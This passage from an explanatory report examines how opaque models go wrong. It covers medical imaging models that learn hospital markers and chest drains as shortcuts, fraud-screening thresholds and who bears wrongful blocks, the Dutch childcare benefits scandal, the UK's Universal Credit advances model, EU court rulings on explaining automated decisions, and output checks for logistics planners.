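A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal markers helped, but most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). A model built for a single hospital can therefore also learn to use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

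Part of the gap in pneumonia rates came from labelling, because Mount Sinai scans were labelled positive even when the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. A network can still learn the shortcut, since it is trained to predict the label, however the label was assigned.

### COVID-19 and the marker in the corner

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another. This matches the two-hospital example with disease rates of 100% and 0%, so a model could reach a perfect AUC of 1 just by recognising the source of each X-ray.

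In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt models that detect COVID-19 in X-rays to see what they had learned. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-positive images from scientific papers and websites with negative images from the NIH. The models did well on new images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from one region.

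The researchers tested other explanations for the drop. It persisted when they used simpler networks, and when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

The researchers then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive collection, multiplied the odds by about 700.

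The models probably also used some real signs of disease. When the team trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive, it clouded the lungs, as COVID-19 does, but it also changed the markers and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of COVID-19. They could not attribute even the performance that remained on the Spanish dataset entirely to the lungs, because some differences in patient position appeared in both datasets.

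DeGrave and colleagues published the journal version in 2021. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they recommended that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. Janizek added that collecting better data had made far more difference than changing the network's design.

Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that test whether a single property, such as sharpness or contrast, separates the positive images from the negative ones. Sharpness and contrast each did so in COVIDx, a widely available dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A dataset that passes these tests may still contain shortcuts based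 on properties that were not tested.

### How a good average hides a failing group

A shortcut does the most harm to patients who have the disease but lack the feature the model relies on. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues measured this for pneumothorax in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). A pneumothorax is a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the space around the lung, and doctors often treat it by putting a tube called a chest drain into that space. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network tested on NIH images and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain.

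The network had an overall AUC of 0.87, which matched the published result for its design. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without one. The overall figure mostly reflected the first group because 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain. Patients with a drain were already being treated. The network performed worse on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

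A model can also do badly on a group of cases without using any shortcut, because those cases are rare or hard to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip-fracture model with a sensitivity of 98.1% across 643 fractures, but only 90.0% for the 38 subtle ones. About four of the roughly 12 missed fractures therefore came from 6% of the cases, and subtle fractures are the ones for which a doctor would most want help. An average can also hide poor performance on a rare type of cancer, images from a little-used scanner or a whole population. *The Case for Local AI Development* raises this concern about former miners in southern Africa, for whom software trained on other people's lungs may be less accurate.

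Experts can list these groups in advance and label the test images, but they may leave out a group that matters. They can also look through the errors for a pattern, as the radiologist did. Alternatively, a program can cluster the images by how similarly the network represents them and compare the clusters' error rates. This worked quite well on the pneumothorax images, where drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. On a set of bone X-rays, the same method failed to separate the known groups. A more basic obstacle, according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), is that the records needed to define a group are often incomplete or missing.

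### Do current models still do this?

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, and adapt it to particular tasks. Some of these models learn from X-rays together with radiologists' reports and can classify an image by comparing it with a written description.

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested how well six image-and-text models detected pneumothorax. Five did better on images with chest drains than on images without, scoring 0.09 to 0.30 higher on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, was no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax on another dataset, so its performance had little room to fall when drains were absent.

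Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained simple classifiers on top of one of the six models and found an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This small gap may be weak evidence that the model does not rely on drains, because they seem to have compared sick patients with drains to patients with healthy lungs who also had drains. A drain cannot distinguish two groups that both have one, so a model could rely heavily on drains and still show a small gap. The drain labels for patients without pneumothorax were also unreliable. They came from a program, and three of the five images that the researchers inspected showed a drain although the label said there was none.

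Foundation models for pathology, which work on microscope images of tissue, also pick up differences between hospitals, whose laboratories stain and scan slides differently. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten models and found that their internal representations could be used to predict the medical centre more accurately than the type of cancer. When classifiers built on these models got the cancer type wrong, it was often because the image resembled images of another cancer from the same centre.

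Training on more data may help somewhat. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues later compared 20 pathology models and found that those trained on more data tended to be less sensitive to which medical centre an image came from. None was fully robust, and correcting both the stain colours and the models' representations did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between centres.

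*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cautions that a network that contains information about the hospital does not necessarily use it. De Jong's error analysis is stronger evidence of such use than the ability to predict the centre, because it links the centre to wrong answers. The review also describes an attempt by Zhang (2026) to remove hospital information from a pathology model. The AUC for recognising the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for recognising disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Removing as much hospital information as possible is not always wise, though, because a hospital that treats severe cases may produce images that differ for medical reasons.

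Most of these experiments used research models with publicly available weights. The results show that the problem persists in newer networks, but a hospital cannot use them to judge how badly a particular commercial product is affected.

### Race in X-rays

In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from their scans alone. The networks identified Black patients with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images. The researchers describe the task as impossible for human experts.

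The researchers could not find out how the networks predicted race. Body mass index predicted it barely better than chance, and the patients' diagnoses were only slightly better predictors than that. Blanking out any one-ninth of the image made almost no difference. Networks still succeeded on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

The team took a network trained only to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86, so the disease network had kept information related to race. The experiment does not show that the original network used this information for diagnosis, because the new layer had been trained to extract it. Banerjee and colleagues thought it likely that such networks use it. Sourget and colleagues, who could also predict race, sex and age from their six models,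 warned against drawing that conclusion.

There is better evidence that errors differ between groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a chest X-ray foundation model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients across five datasets, and that these gaps were larger than radiologists'. Sourget and colleagues found clear gaps by age but smaller ones by sex and race. The two results may be compatible, because Sourget and colleagues measured how well the models ranked patients within each group. A model can rank Black patients well against each other but still miss disease in them more often if it gives them lower scores overall and the same threshold applies to everyone.

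The cause of the gaps is less clear. A model may have seen too few images of a group, or the labels for that group may be worse, and either could lead to missed diagnoses even if the model doesn't use race. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering the training images made race harder to detect and the results fairer. This is consistent with race acting as a shortcut, but altering the images could have improved the models in other ways. Hospitals can act on the gaps before the cause is known, but they have to compare error rates between groups, because a radiologist reviewing one scan at a time cannot see that a model treats a group differently.

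### What an explanation could reveal

People could spot some of these faults if they could see which parts of a scan a model relied on, for example through a heat map. Other faults would show up only when the model was tested on different data.

| Fault | Could an explanation reveal it? | What data would reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on a marker or printed text | Often, because it sits in one place | Copies of the same scans with the marker swapped or removed |
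| Reliance on a chest drain | Often | Test cases sorted by whether the patient has a drain |
| Reliance on scanner noise, contrast or compression | Rarely, because it covers the whole image | Sick and healthy patients scanned on each machine |
| Use of signals related to race | Probably not by location, since no region stands out | Error rates for each group, and tests that weaken the signal |
| Failure on a rare subtype | Not reliably, as nothing in the other cases need look wrong | Enough labelled cases of that subtype |

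An explanation has the clearest advantage over data from another hospital when a model detects pneumothorax by looking for chest drains. Doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so the model may do well at every hospital that tests it but fail on emergency patients who have not been treated yet. A heat map that highlights the drain could reveal the problem immediately.

The advantage disappears when a cue is too subtle for people to recognise, a possibility that *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) considers. Suppose every COVID-19 scan comes from one hospital and every healthy scan from another, and a heat map highlights the lungs. The network may be responding to the infection or to the way the first hospital's software renders lung tissue. The map would look the same in both cases, and telling them apart would require scans of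 healthy patients from the first hospital or COVID-19 patients from the second.

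## How fraud screening fails and who pays for its errors

Payment-fraud software usually decides alone and in a fraction of a second, whereas a radiologist has about two minutes for a screening mammogram and can ask colleagues about a difficult one. Because fraud is rare, even an accurate system can stop far more honest payments than fraudulent ones. Public authorities use similar models to screen benefit claims.

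### From payment to decision in a quarter of a second

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, describe how the payment company Ant International scores card payments. The whole sequence has to finish within 250 milliseconds:

1. Software collects the features, which are the facts the model uses as inputs. They include the details of the payment, the earlier payments made by the same customer, card and device, and a summary of the customer's links to other users. The company computes that summary in advance, but fetching the payment histories takes 50 to 60 milliseconds.
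2. A neural network with about 7 billion parameters turns the features into a risk score, in 47 milliseconds on average.
3. Another program combines the score with fixed rules and a limit on how many payments the company is willing to interfere with, and returns a decision.

Most payments score below the threshold and go through. If a payment scores above it, the system can block the payment, ask for extra authentication (for example, a confirmation in the customer's banking app) or send the case to an analyst. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a bank's system that chooses between blocking a payment and sending it to analysts based on the payment's size and the model's confidence. No analyst can decide in a quarter of a second, so the bank must either hold a payment sent for review or let it through and investigate afterwards. Extra authentication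 is usually the mildest response, but a customer with a flat phone battery may not be able to complete it.

Explanations take time, and the money-laundering screening system in *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) has a limit of 200 milliseconds. It explains only the payments that raise an alert, which were 98 of 2,000 in one test. If it wrongly clears a payment, the bank has no explanation on file of why the payment looked safe.

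### Why most stopped payments can be honest

Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model has a sensitivity of 80% and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments. It catches 800 frauds and stops 9,990 of the 999,000 honest payments, so its precision is 800 ÷ 10,790, or about 7%. The table compares this model with one that raises a tenth as many false alarms, and shows how the original model performs when fraud is more common.

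| Frauds per million payments | Honest payments wrongly flagged | Frauds caught | Honest payments stopped | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| 34,400 | 1% | 27,520 | 9,656 | 74% |

The 3.4% fraud rate in the last row comes from the test data in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026), where 4,064 of 118,108 payments were fraudulent. A model with 74% precision on such data could have only 7% precision at a bank where one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, even if it distinguished fraudulent from legitimate payments equally well in both settings.

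The bank system in *Extended Empirical Validation* reportedly handles 4.2 million payments a day, of which 0.08% are fraudulent. Its reported sensitivity is 83% and its precision is 71%. If both figures held on live payments, the system would wrongly flag about 1,140 honest payments a day, or one in 3,700. But the precision was measured on a separate evaluation set, and it would be lower in live use if fraud was more common in that set than in live payments.

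Some companies decide how many payments to flag and let that determine the threshold. Ant International intervenes in the riskiest 0.5%. The system in *Topological Fraud Detection* regularly recalculates its threshold from recent scores to keep false alarms within a fixed limit. Such limits prevent a sudden surge in blocked customers or a queue that analysts can't clear. But a company that always stops the top 0.5% will stop 5,000 payments in every million, even on a day with hardly any fraud. With 1,000 frauds per million, even a perfect model would stop four legitimate payments for every fraud.

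From June to August 2026, Ant International had three models score live payments without acting on the scores. Of the payments that later proved risky, the new network placed 29.8% in its top 0.5% of scores, an older network 16.5% and an ensemble of decision trees 7.4%. Even the best model missed about 70% of the risky payments at that cutoff. When the models then made real decisions, the share of money returned after cardholders disputed payments was 28% lower with the new network than with the trees. These figures, which the company reported itself, support using the new network instead of the older models, but not instead of an interpretable model, because the comparison did not include one.

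### Whose losses determine the threshold

A bank can set its threshold with the same calculation as the shop in the earlier example. If a fraud costs the bank *L*, a wrongful block costs it *C* and the probability of fraud is *p*, blocking is cheaper when *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or when *p* is above *C* ÷ (*L* + *C*). If the bank loses €200 per fraud and €10 in fees and staff time per wrongful block, the threshold is 10 ÷ 210, or about 4.8%. Among payments just above that threshold, the bank blocks about 20 honest ones for every fraud it stops and still breaks even.

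The €10 doesn't include the cost to the customer, such as a missed train or an hour on the phone. If that averages €30, the full cost of a wrongful block is €40 and the threshold should be 40 ÷ 240, or 16.7%. Because the bank counts only its own costs, it also blocks payments with a fraud probability between 4.8% and 16.7%.

If the bank blocks 1,000 payments that each have a 10% probability of fraud, it avoids €20,000 in fraud and spends €9,000 on wrongful blocks, a net gain of €11,000. The 900 honest customers lose €27,000 in total. Some of that loss will reach the bank if annoyed customers leave, but it affects the threshold only if the bank includes it in *C*.

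A bank that ignores its customers' losses can also block too few transfers. If a fraudster tricks someone into making a transfer and the bank does not have to refund it, *L* is close to zero for the bank, however much the victim has lost.

*PixSim* (2026) compares different ways of stopping fraudulent instant payments in a simulation. Without intervention, victims lost 78% of the money at stake. Blocking payments above a threshold reduced the loss to 57% when the scoring model had an AUC of 0.82. Including the assumed harm to honest customers raised the total to 61%, so blocking was still worthwhile. With the weakest model tested, the combined loss and harm from blocking came to 7.8 times the money at stake, so doing nothing would have been better. A bank that counted only fraud losses would miss the harm to honest customers. The results depend on how heavily the simulation weights a wrongful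 block, and no public figures show how accurate real models of this kind are.

This harm comes from the costs and threshold the bank chose, which are part of the procedure around the model. Opacity makes it worse when neither the customer nor the bank's staff can tell why the payment looked suspicious, because they then don't know what evidence would clear it.

### Why fraudsters make models age quickly

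Unlike tumours, fraudsters adapt when software starts detecting them. They can usually tell whether a payment has gone through, so they abandon methods that fail and repeat those that work. As a result, the past frauds the model learned from gradually become less like current ones. This is concept drift, a change in the relation between the inputs and the right answer. Honest customers also change their habits, for example by adopting a new way to pay, and a model may mistake the new habit for fraud.

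Developers can retrain the model, but first they need confirmed examples of the new fraud, and confirmation takes time. *Topological Fraud Detection* examines fraud rings, which are groups of fraudulent accounts connected through, for instance, shared devices. In its data, 78% of a ring's transactions occurred before any institution had confirmed the ring. With a seven-day delay in confirmation, the share rose to 89%. Even if banks shared every confirmed case immediately, they could use that information against only the remaining 22% of transactions, or 11% with the delay.

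Ant International tried to reduce the number of confirmed frauds its network needed to learn from by first training it on payment histories without fraud labels. The Hong Kong payment service AlipayHK had only 732 examples of fraud for training. After the company adapted the pretrained network using a tenth of the labelled data, the network placed 27.8% of frauds among the 0.5% of payments it ranked riskiest, compared with 10.4% for the same kind of network trained from scratch on all the labelled data. Pretraining could shorten the wait before a model can be retrained, although the experiment tested the network on a different business, not on a new type of fraud.

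An interpretable model would age too, although its owner might find the outdated rule sooner.

### When a bank freezes or closes an account

A frozen account usually does more harm than a declined card. It can stop someone from paying rent or buying food, and a closed account can leave them with nowhere to receive their wages. Banks freeze accounts when they suspect that a thief has gained access or that the customer is laundering money. A model's alert can start an investigation, but banks rarely tell customers whether it did, so it is hard to tell how many wrongful freezes began with a model.

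Much of the harm depends on whether the bank investigates the alert within hours or weeks, and on whether it lets the customer withdraw money for essentials in the meantime. An opaque model can prolong an account freeze if the analyst receives only a score and has to guess what to investigate.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

Payment-fraud models are mostly used to catch strangers using someone else's card or account, while benefit-fraud models are used to catch claimants who have given false information. Banks learn about many frauds from the victims, but benefits authorities rely on their own officials to decide which claims were fraudulent. A model trained on those decisions can learn the officials' mistakes and prejudices.

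The Dutch tax authority used a model to select childcare benefit applications for closer review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes it as a self-learning system that scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including second nationality. NL Times reported that the model also gave higher risk scores to people with low incomes from at least March 2016.

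The tax authority should have removed its records of dual nationality in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the authority told the Dutch privacy regulator it had stopped using the information in the model in October 2018 and had deleted it by mid-2020. The regulator later fined the authority €2.7 million for keeping the records and using them to decide whom to investigate, according to DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021).

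The authority could demand that families repay a whole year's benefit even over a small error or a missing document. A press account in the AI Incident Database reports that the authority penalised families on suspicion alone, that debts pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty and that more than a thousand children were taken into foster care. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Investigators also targeted the customers of entire childminding agencies, so the model did not select all of these families.

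The discrimination came largely from the chosen inputs, and the ruinous debts came from the procedure. Opacity contributed because the officials who reviewed the selected applications by hand didn't know why the model had selected them, so they couldn't recognise and dismiss a suspicion based on nationality. People can also discriminate without a model. In a separate case about a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, an internal investigation found that tax office staff had been told to use people's nationality and appearance to judge fraud risk (WTOP, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022).

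### The British model for benefit advances

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for a repayable advance to cover their bills until their first regular payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score these requests for fraud risk and passes the high-risk ones to staff, who approve or refuse them.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred requests from different groups and how often staff then refused them. A value of 2 means that a group's requests were referred, or refused after referral, twice as often as the comparison group's.

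| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral ended in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
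| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People over 65 made up only 0.1% of the data, so their extreme figure is unreliable. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more worrying because the model referred them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, although their referrals were much less likely to end in refusal. DWP acknowledged that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and decided to retrain it.

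Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as likely to be correct as referrals of UK nationals. But the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, so they also had at least 2.27 times as many unfounded referrals per request.

DWP considers the result for couples good because both their figures are below 1. However, a referral of a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be correct as a referral of a single person. If more than about 21% of single people's referrals were correct, couples had more incorrect referrals per request than single people. Outsiders cannot check whether this was the case because the published tables contain only ratios.

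The assessment counts a referral as correct if staff refused the advance, so even a wrongly refused honest claimant counts as a success for the model. The disparities may also partly reflect real fraud. DWP points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so their requests may resemble honest requests from a particular group.

The procedure does much more to protect claimants than the Dutch one did. Staff don't see the score and are not told that a referral came from the model, and DWP mixes in randomly chosen low-risk requests. When staff approved a high-risk request, the median delay was one day. Even one day may be hard for someone with no money, and the median doesn't show how long the worst-affected claimants waited, but a one-day delay is far less serious than the debts in the Dutch case. DWP has not published how many honest people were refused.

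*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, during which staff refused about 7,000 of the requests it had flagged. DWP would not say whether the savings exceeded the model's cost. It says the model is about three times as good as random selection at finding fraud, which may be true even if the savings are too small to justify the extra scrutiny.

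The cause of the disparities is unclear. The IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, saw classified information and was satisfied that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). Other inputs could still be associated with nationality, much as a postcode can be associated with ethnicity. The fairness assessment could not test for bias by race or sex because too few of the referred claimants had answered the optional equality questions.

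DWP withholds the model's architecture, training data and other details from its public transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, under a freedom-of-information exemption for law enforcement. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the model is opaque in the technical sense, since it could be a short scorecard or a large neural network. The obstacle for claimants is secrecy, which would remain even if DWP switched to an interpretable model.

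### What an affected person can demand

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some rights against secret or unexplained decisions. Article 15 entitles them to the personal data an organisation holds about them and to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions covered by Article 22. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

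An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having one company produce the score and another make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights because they were trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the decisions. The lender could not explain the score either, because it did not have the information.

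The EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it, according to Matheson's *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision-making Under the GDPR*. The case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* notes that a bank employee had formally refused the loan. A person's signature therefore does not avoid Article 22 of the GDPR if the score largely determined the outcome. Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected has not invoked it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

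The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) explains what information a person can expect about an automated decision. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The agency later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. It said it had given certain data about her equal weight, but this did not explain why the assessment had gone against her.

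The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise, easy to understand and show her which data were used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court also ruled that a system's complexity does not release its owner from the duty to explain. It suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how far the result would have changed with different personal data.

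A company can provide that kind of explanation for an opaque model by changing an input and running the model again. For example, it could tell an applicant that she would have been accepted if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She could then correct the date if it was wrong, or argue that time at an address is weak evidence of whether she pays her bills. But the explanation covers only the changes the company tried, and it does not show that the model's reasoning is sound.

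Both judgments concern creditworthiness, so applying them to fraud screening requires some caution. A single declined purchase will often be too minor for Article 22, while a frozen current account could well have a significant enough effect. If a bank almost always follows an outside company's fraud score, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the score itself could be the automated decision. The GDPR's recitals, which help courts interpret its articles, also say that laws may authorise automated decisions to monitor and prevent fraud. The British model's legal position is different because staff decide without seeing the score and the CJEU's recent judgments do not bind UK courts.

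### When the reasons can stay secret

A company cannot refuse an explanation just by calling its model a trade secret. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the company's interests against the individual's and decides how much to disclose, so the individual may never see the details. The Court also ruled that the GDPR does not allow a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

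A better reason for secrecy is that an explanation showing honest customers which change would have got a payment approved would show fraudsters the same thing. The GDPR allows laws to restrict people's rights to prevent crime if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. A bank could often explain the general ground for a block, such as an unusual delivery address, without disclosing thresholds or weights. It could also let customers prove their identity, which matters more to most honest customers than knowing the reason.

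DWP relies on the same risk to justify the gaps in its transparency record. Trendall quotes Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, who objects that people can challenge exemptions in freedom-of-information requests but not in these records. She says departments therefore risk "marking their own homework". Independent inspection would address part of this objection without publishing anything useful to fraudsters, but the public would still have to trust the inspector, as it must with the IMA's classified review.

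Money-laundering law restricts explanations most severely. Banks must report suspicions to the authorities and are generally forbidden to tell the customer about the report, because a launderer could then move the money or destroy evidence. An honest customer with a frozen account may therefore receive only a vague message, even if the bank's staff know exactly what caused the alert. An interpretable model would help staff clear the customer sooner, but they still could not disclose the report.

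## Opaque models in logistics and the checks placed around them

A wrong sales forecast leaves a shop with empty shelves or rotting fruit. A bad route delays deliveries or exhausts a driver. A cargo scanner can miss a weapon, and a robot or driverless lorry can injure someone. Companies check these systems in different ways, partly because the harm differs and partly because some outputs are much easier to check.

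### Forecasts and the orders they trigger

The German online retailer Otto let a deep-learning system order stock without human approval. The Economist reported in 2017 that the system bought about 200,000 items a month from other brands and predicted with 90% accuracy what would sell within 30 days, and that surplus stock had fallen by a fifth. These figures are old and appear to be Otto's own. A somewhat more independent test came in 2022 from the Pacific Coast Food Waste Commitment, a partnership of grocers and public authorities on the American west coast. Two grocery chains tried AI ordering systems for fresh food, and waste fell by an average of 14.8% per store.

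Even with a perfect forecast of the odds, a buyer must weigh the risk of shortage against the risk of waste. Suppose a shop loses €6 in profit for every crate of strawberries it is short and €4 for every crate left over. It should order enough crates to have a 6 ÷ (6 + 4), or 60%, chance of meeting all demand. A hospital pharmacy would choose a far higher figure for a vital drug, because a shortage harms patients and the surplus can usually be stored.

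A forecasting model's mistakes can also distort the sales data it learns from. If customers want 120 crates but the model orders 80, the shop sells 80, and the forecast looks exactly right in the sales records. A model that learns from those records will order 80 again. An interpretable model would make the same mistake. The remedy for both is to record when the shelf became empty and estimate the lost sales. A fixed ceiling on orders, such as twice the best week's sales, prevents a different error, in which a faulty input makes the software order 12,000 crates.

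### Checking a route before the driver sets off

UPS plans its American delivery routes with a program called ORION. A driver with 120 stops could visit them in more orders than anyone could list, so neither the driver nor the dispatcher can retrace how the program chose one. By 2016, UPS estimated that ORION was saving about 100 million miles a year. The estimate covers distance and fuel but not drivers' workload or injuries.

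The ceiling on strawberry orders is a simple output check, a separately verified rule that tests or limits what an opaque model proposes. For routes, a small second program accepts the planner's proposal, limits it or replaces it with a safe alternative. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The planner can be as complicated as its developers like, because the safety guarantee comes from the second program, which is short enough to test thoroughly.

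Suppose a planner proposes a day with 9 hours 40 minutes of driving. EU rules for most heavy lorries limit driving to nine hours a day, with an extension to ten hours on no more than two days a week. They also limit driving to 90 hours over any two consecutive weeks. The checking program therefore needs the driver's record as well as the plan:

| Extended days already used this week | Hours driven this week and last | Result |
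|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | Accept, and record the second extended day |
| 2 | 70 | Limit to 9 hours, because no extension is left |
| 1 | 81 | Limit to 9 hours, because the plan would bring the total to 90 hours 40 minutes |

The program could limit the plan by giving the last few stops to another lorry. If no lorry is free, it could replace the whole plan with a standard route a dispatcher has already approved.

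The program also has to check breaks and rest. A driver must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving, so 9 hours 40 minutes of driving requires two breaks and takes at least 11 hours 10 minutes in total. A normal daily rest of 11 hours leaves 13 hours for driving, breaks and other work. That gives the driver 1 hour 50 minutes for loading, unloading and paperwork. The checking program should reject a plan that needs three hours for these tasks, unless the driver may take one of the shorter rests that the rules occasionally allow.

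The checking program relies on estimated driving times. If the opaque planner supplies them and underestimates the traffic, the program will approve a day's schedule that turns out to be illegal. The program should take its times from another source or add a margin. The lorry's tachograph records of actual driving will later show how often the estimates were wrong.

### Lawful plans that injure people

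An output check enforces only the rules written into it. For example, a check on driving time would approve a parcel round with four hours of driving and 180 stops in a nine-hour shift. The remaining five hours allow 100 seconds per stop to park, find the parcel, climb the stairs and get a signature, so the driver can keep up only by running, skipping breaks or speeding between addresses.

Bicycle couriers do not have even the limits that apply to lorry drivers. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked an average of 63 hours a week. It also cites a study by the Technical University of Dresden, in which delivery riders in Germany averaged nearly one traffic accident a year, and about five in their first year. Neither result isolates the effect of the software, since inexperience and heavy traffic also cause accidents.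 But some workers Human Rights Watch interviewed around the world said that bonuses, ratings and other pressure from the apps had pushed them to accept unsafe jobs.

A company can also check the plan against a minimum time per stop or a maximum number of heavy parcels per shift. It needs records of injuries and near misses for each route to set those limits, because the plan does not show which pace is harmful.

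### Cargo scans have no simple check

A short program can add up driving hours but cannot determine whether an X-ray of a container shows a weapon. That check would take a second image model, which could be just as opaque as the first. A readable model may not be an option either, since INSEAD Knowledge lists air cargo images among the tasks where opaque models may be superior.

Published results come mostly from experiments. In 2016, researchers at University College London reported a network that found every car hidden in a test set of cargo X-rays, while wrongly flagging 0.22% of images without cars. At a port that scans 1,000 containers a day, this would mean about two false alarms a day. But cars are large and have a familiar shape. Microsoft's Project SEEKER, which the company tested at Heathrow Airport with the UK Border Force, looked for ivory and other wildlife products in baggage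 and cargo. Microsoft said it detected more than 70% of these items, which means it could still miss nearly three in ten.

There seem to be no public figures on how often any scanning system in routine use misses a threat. Authorities have good reason not to tell smugglers what their scanners miss, and they may not know the miss rate because nobody reports the contraband that gets through.

Authorities can estimate how much contraband the model misses by opening a random sample of the containers it cleared. If inspectors open 300 and find nothing, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of cleared containers hold contraband that a search would find. At a port that clears 1,000 containers a day, that could still be ten a day. Estimating a rarer threat requires many more searches, so authorities also send test objects through the scanner.

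### Keeping robots at a safe distance

In July 2025 Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot and introduced a model called DeepFleet to coordinate the robots' movements. According to Amazon, DeepFleet cuts the fleet's travel time by 10%. The announcement included no injury figures for the model.

Nobody needs to understand such a planner to stop a robot from hitting a worker. ISO 10218-2, the international standard for industrial robot installations, which ISO revised in 2025, includes a method called speed and separation monitoring. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and a safety controller slows or stops the robot if that distance becomes too short. The minimum is the sum of four distances:

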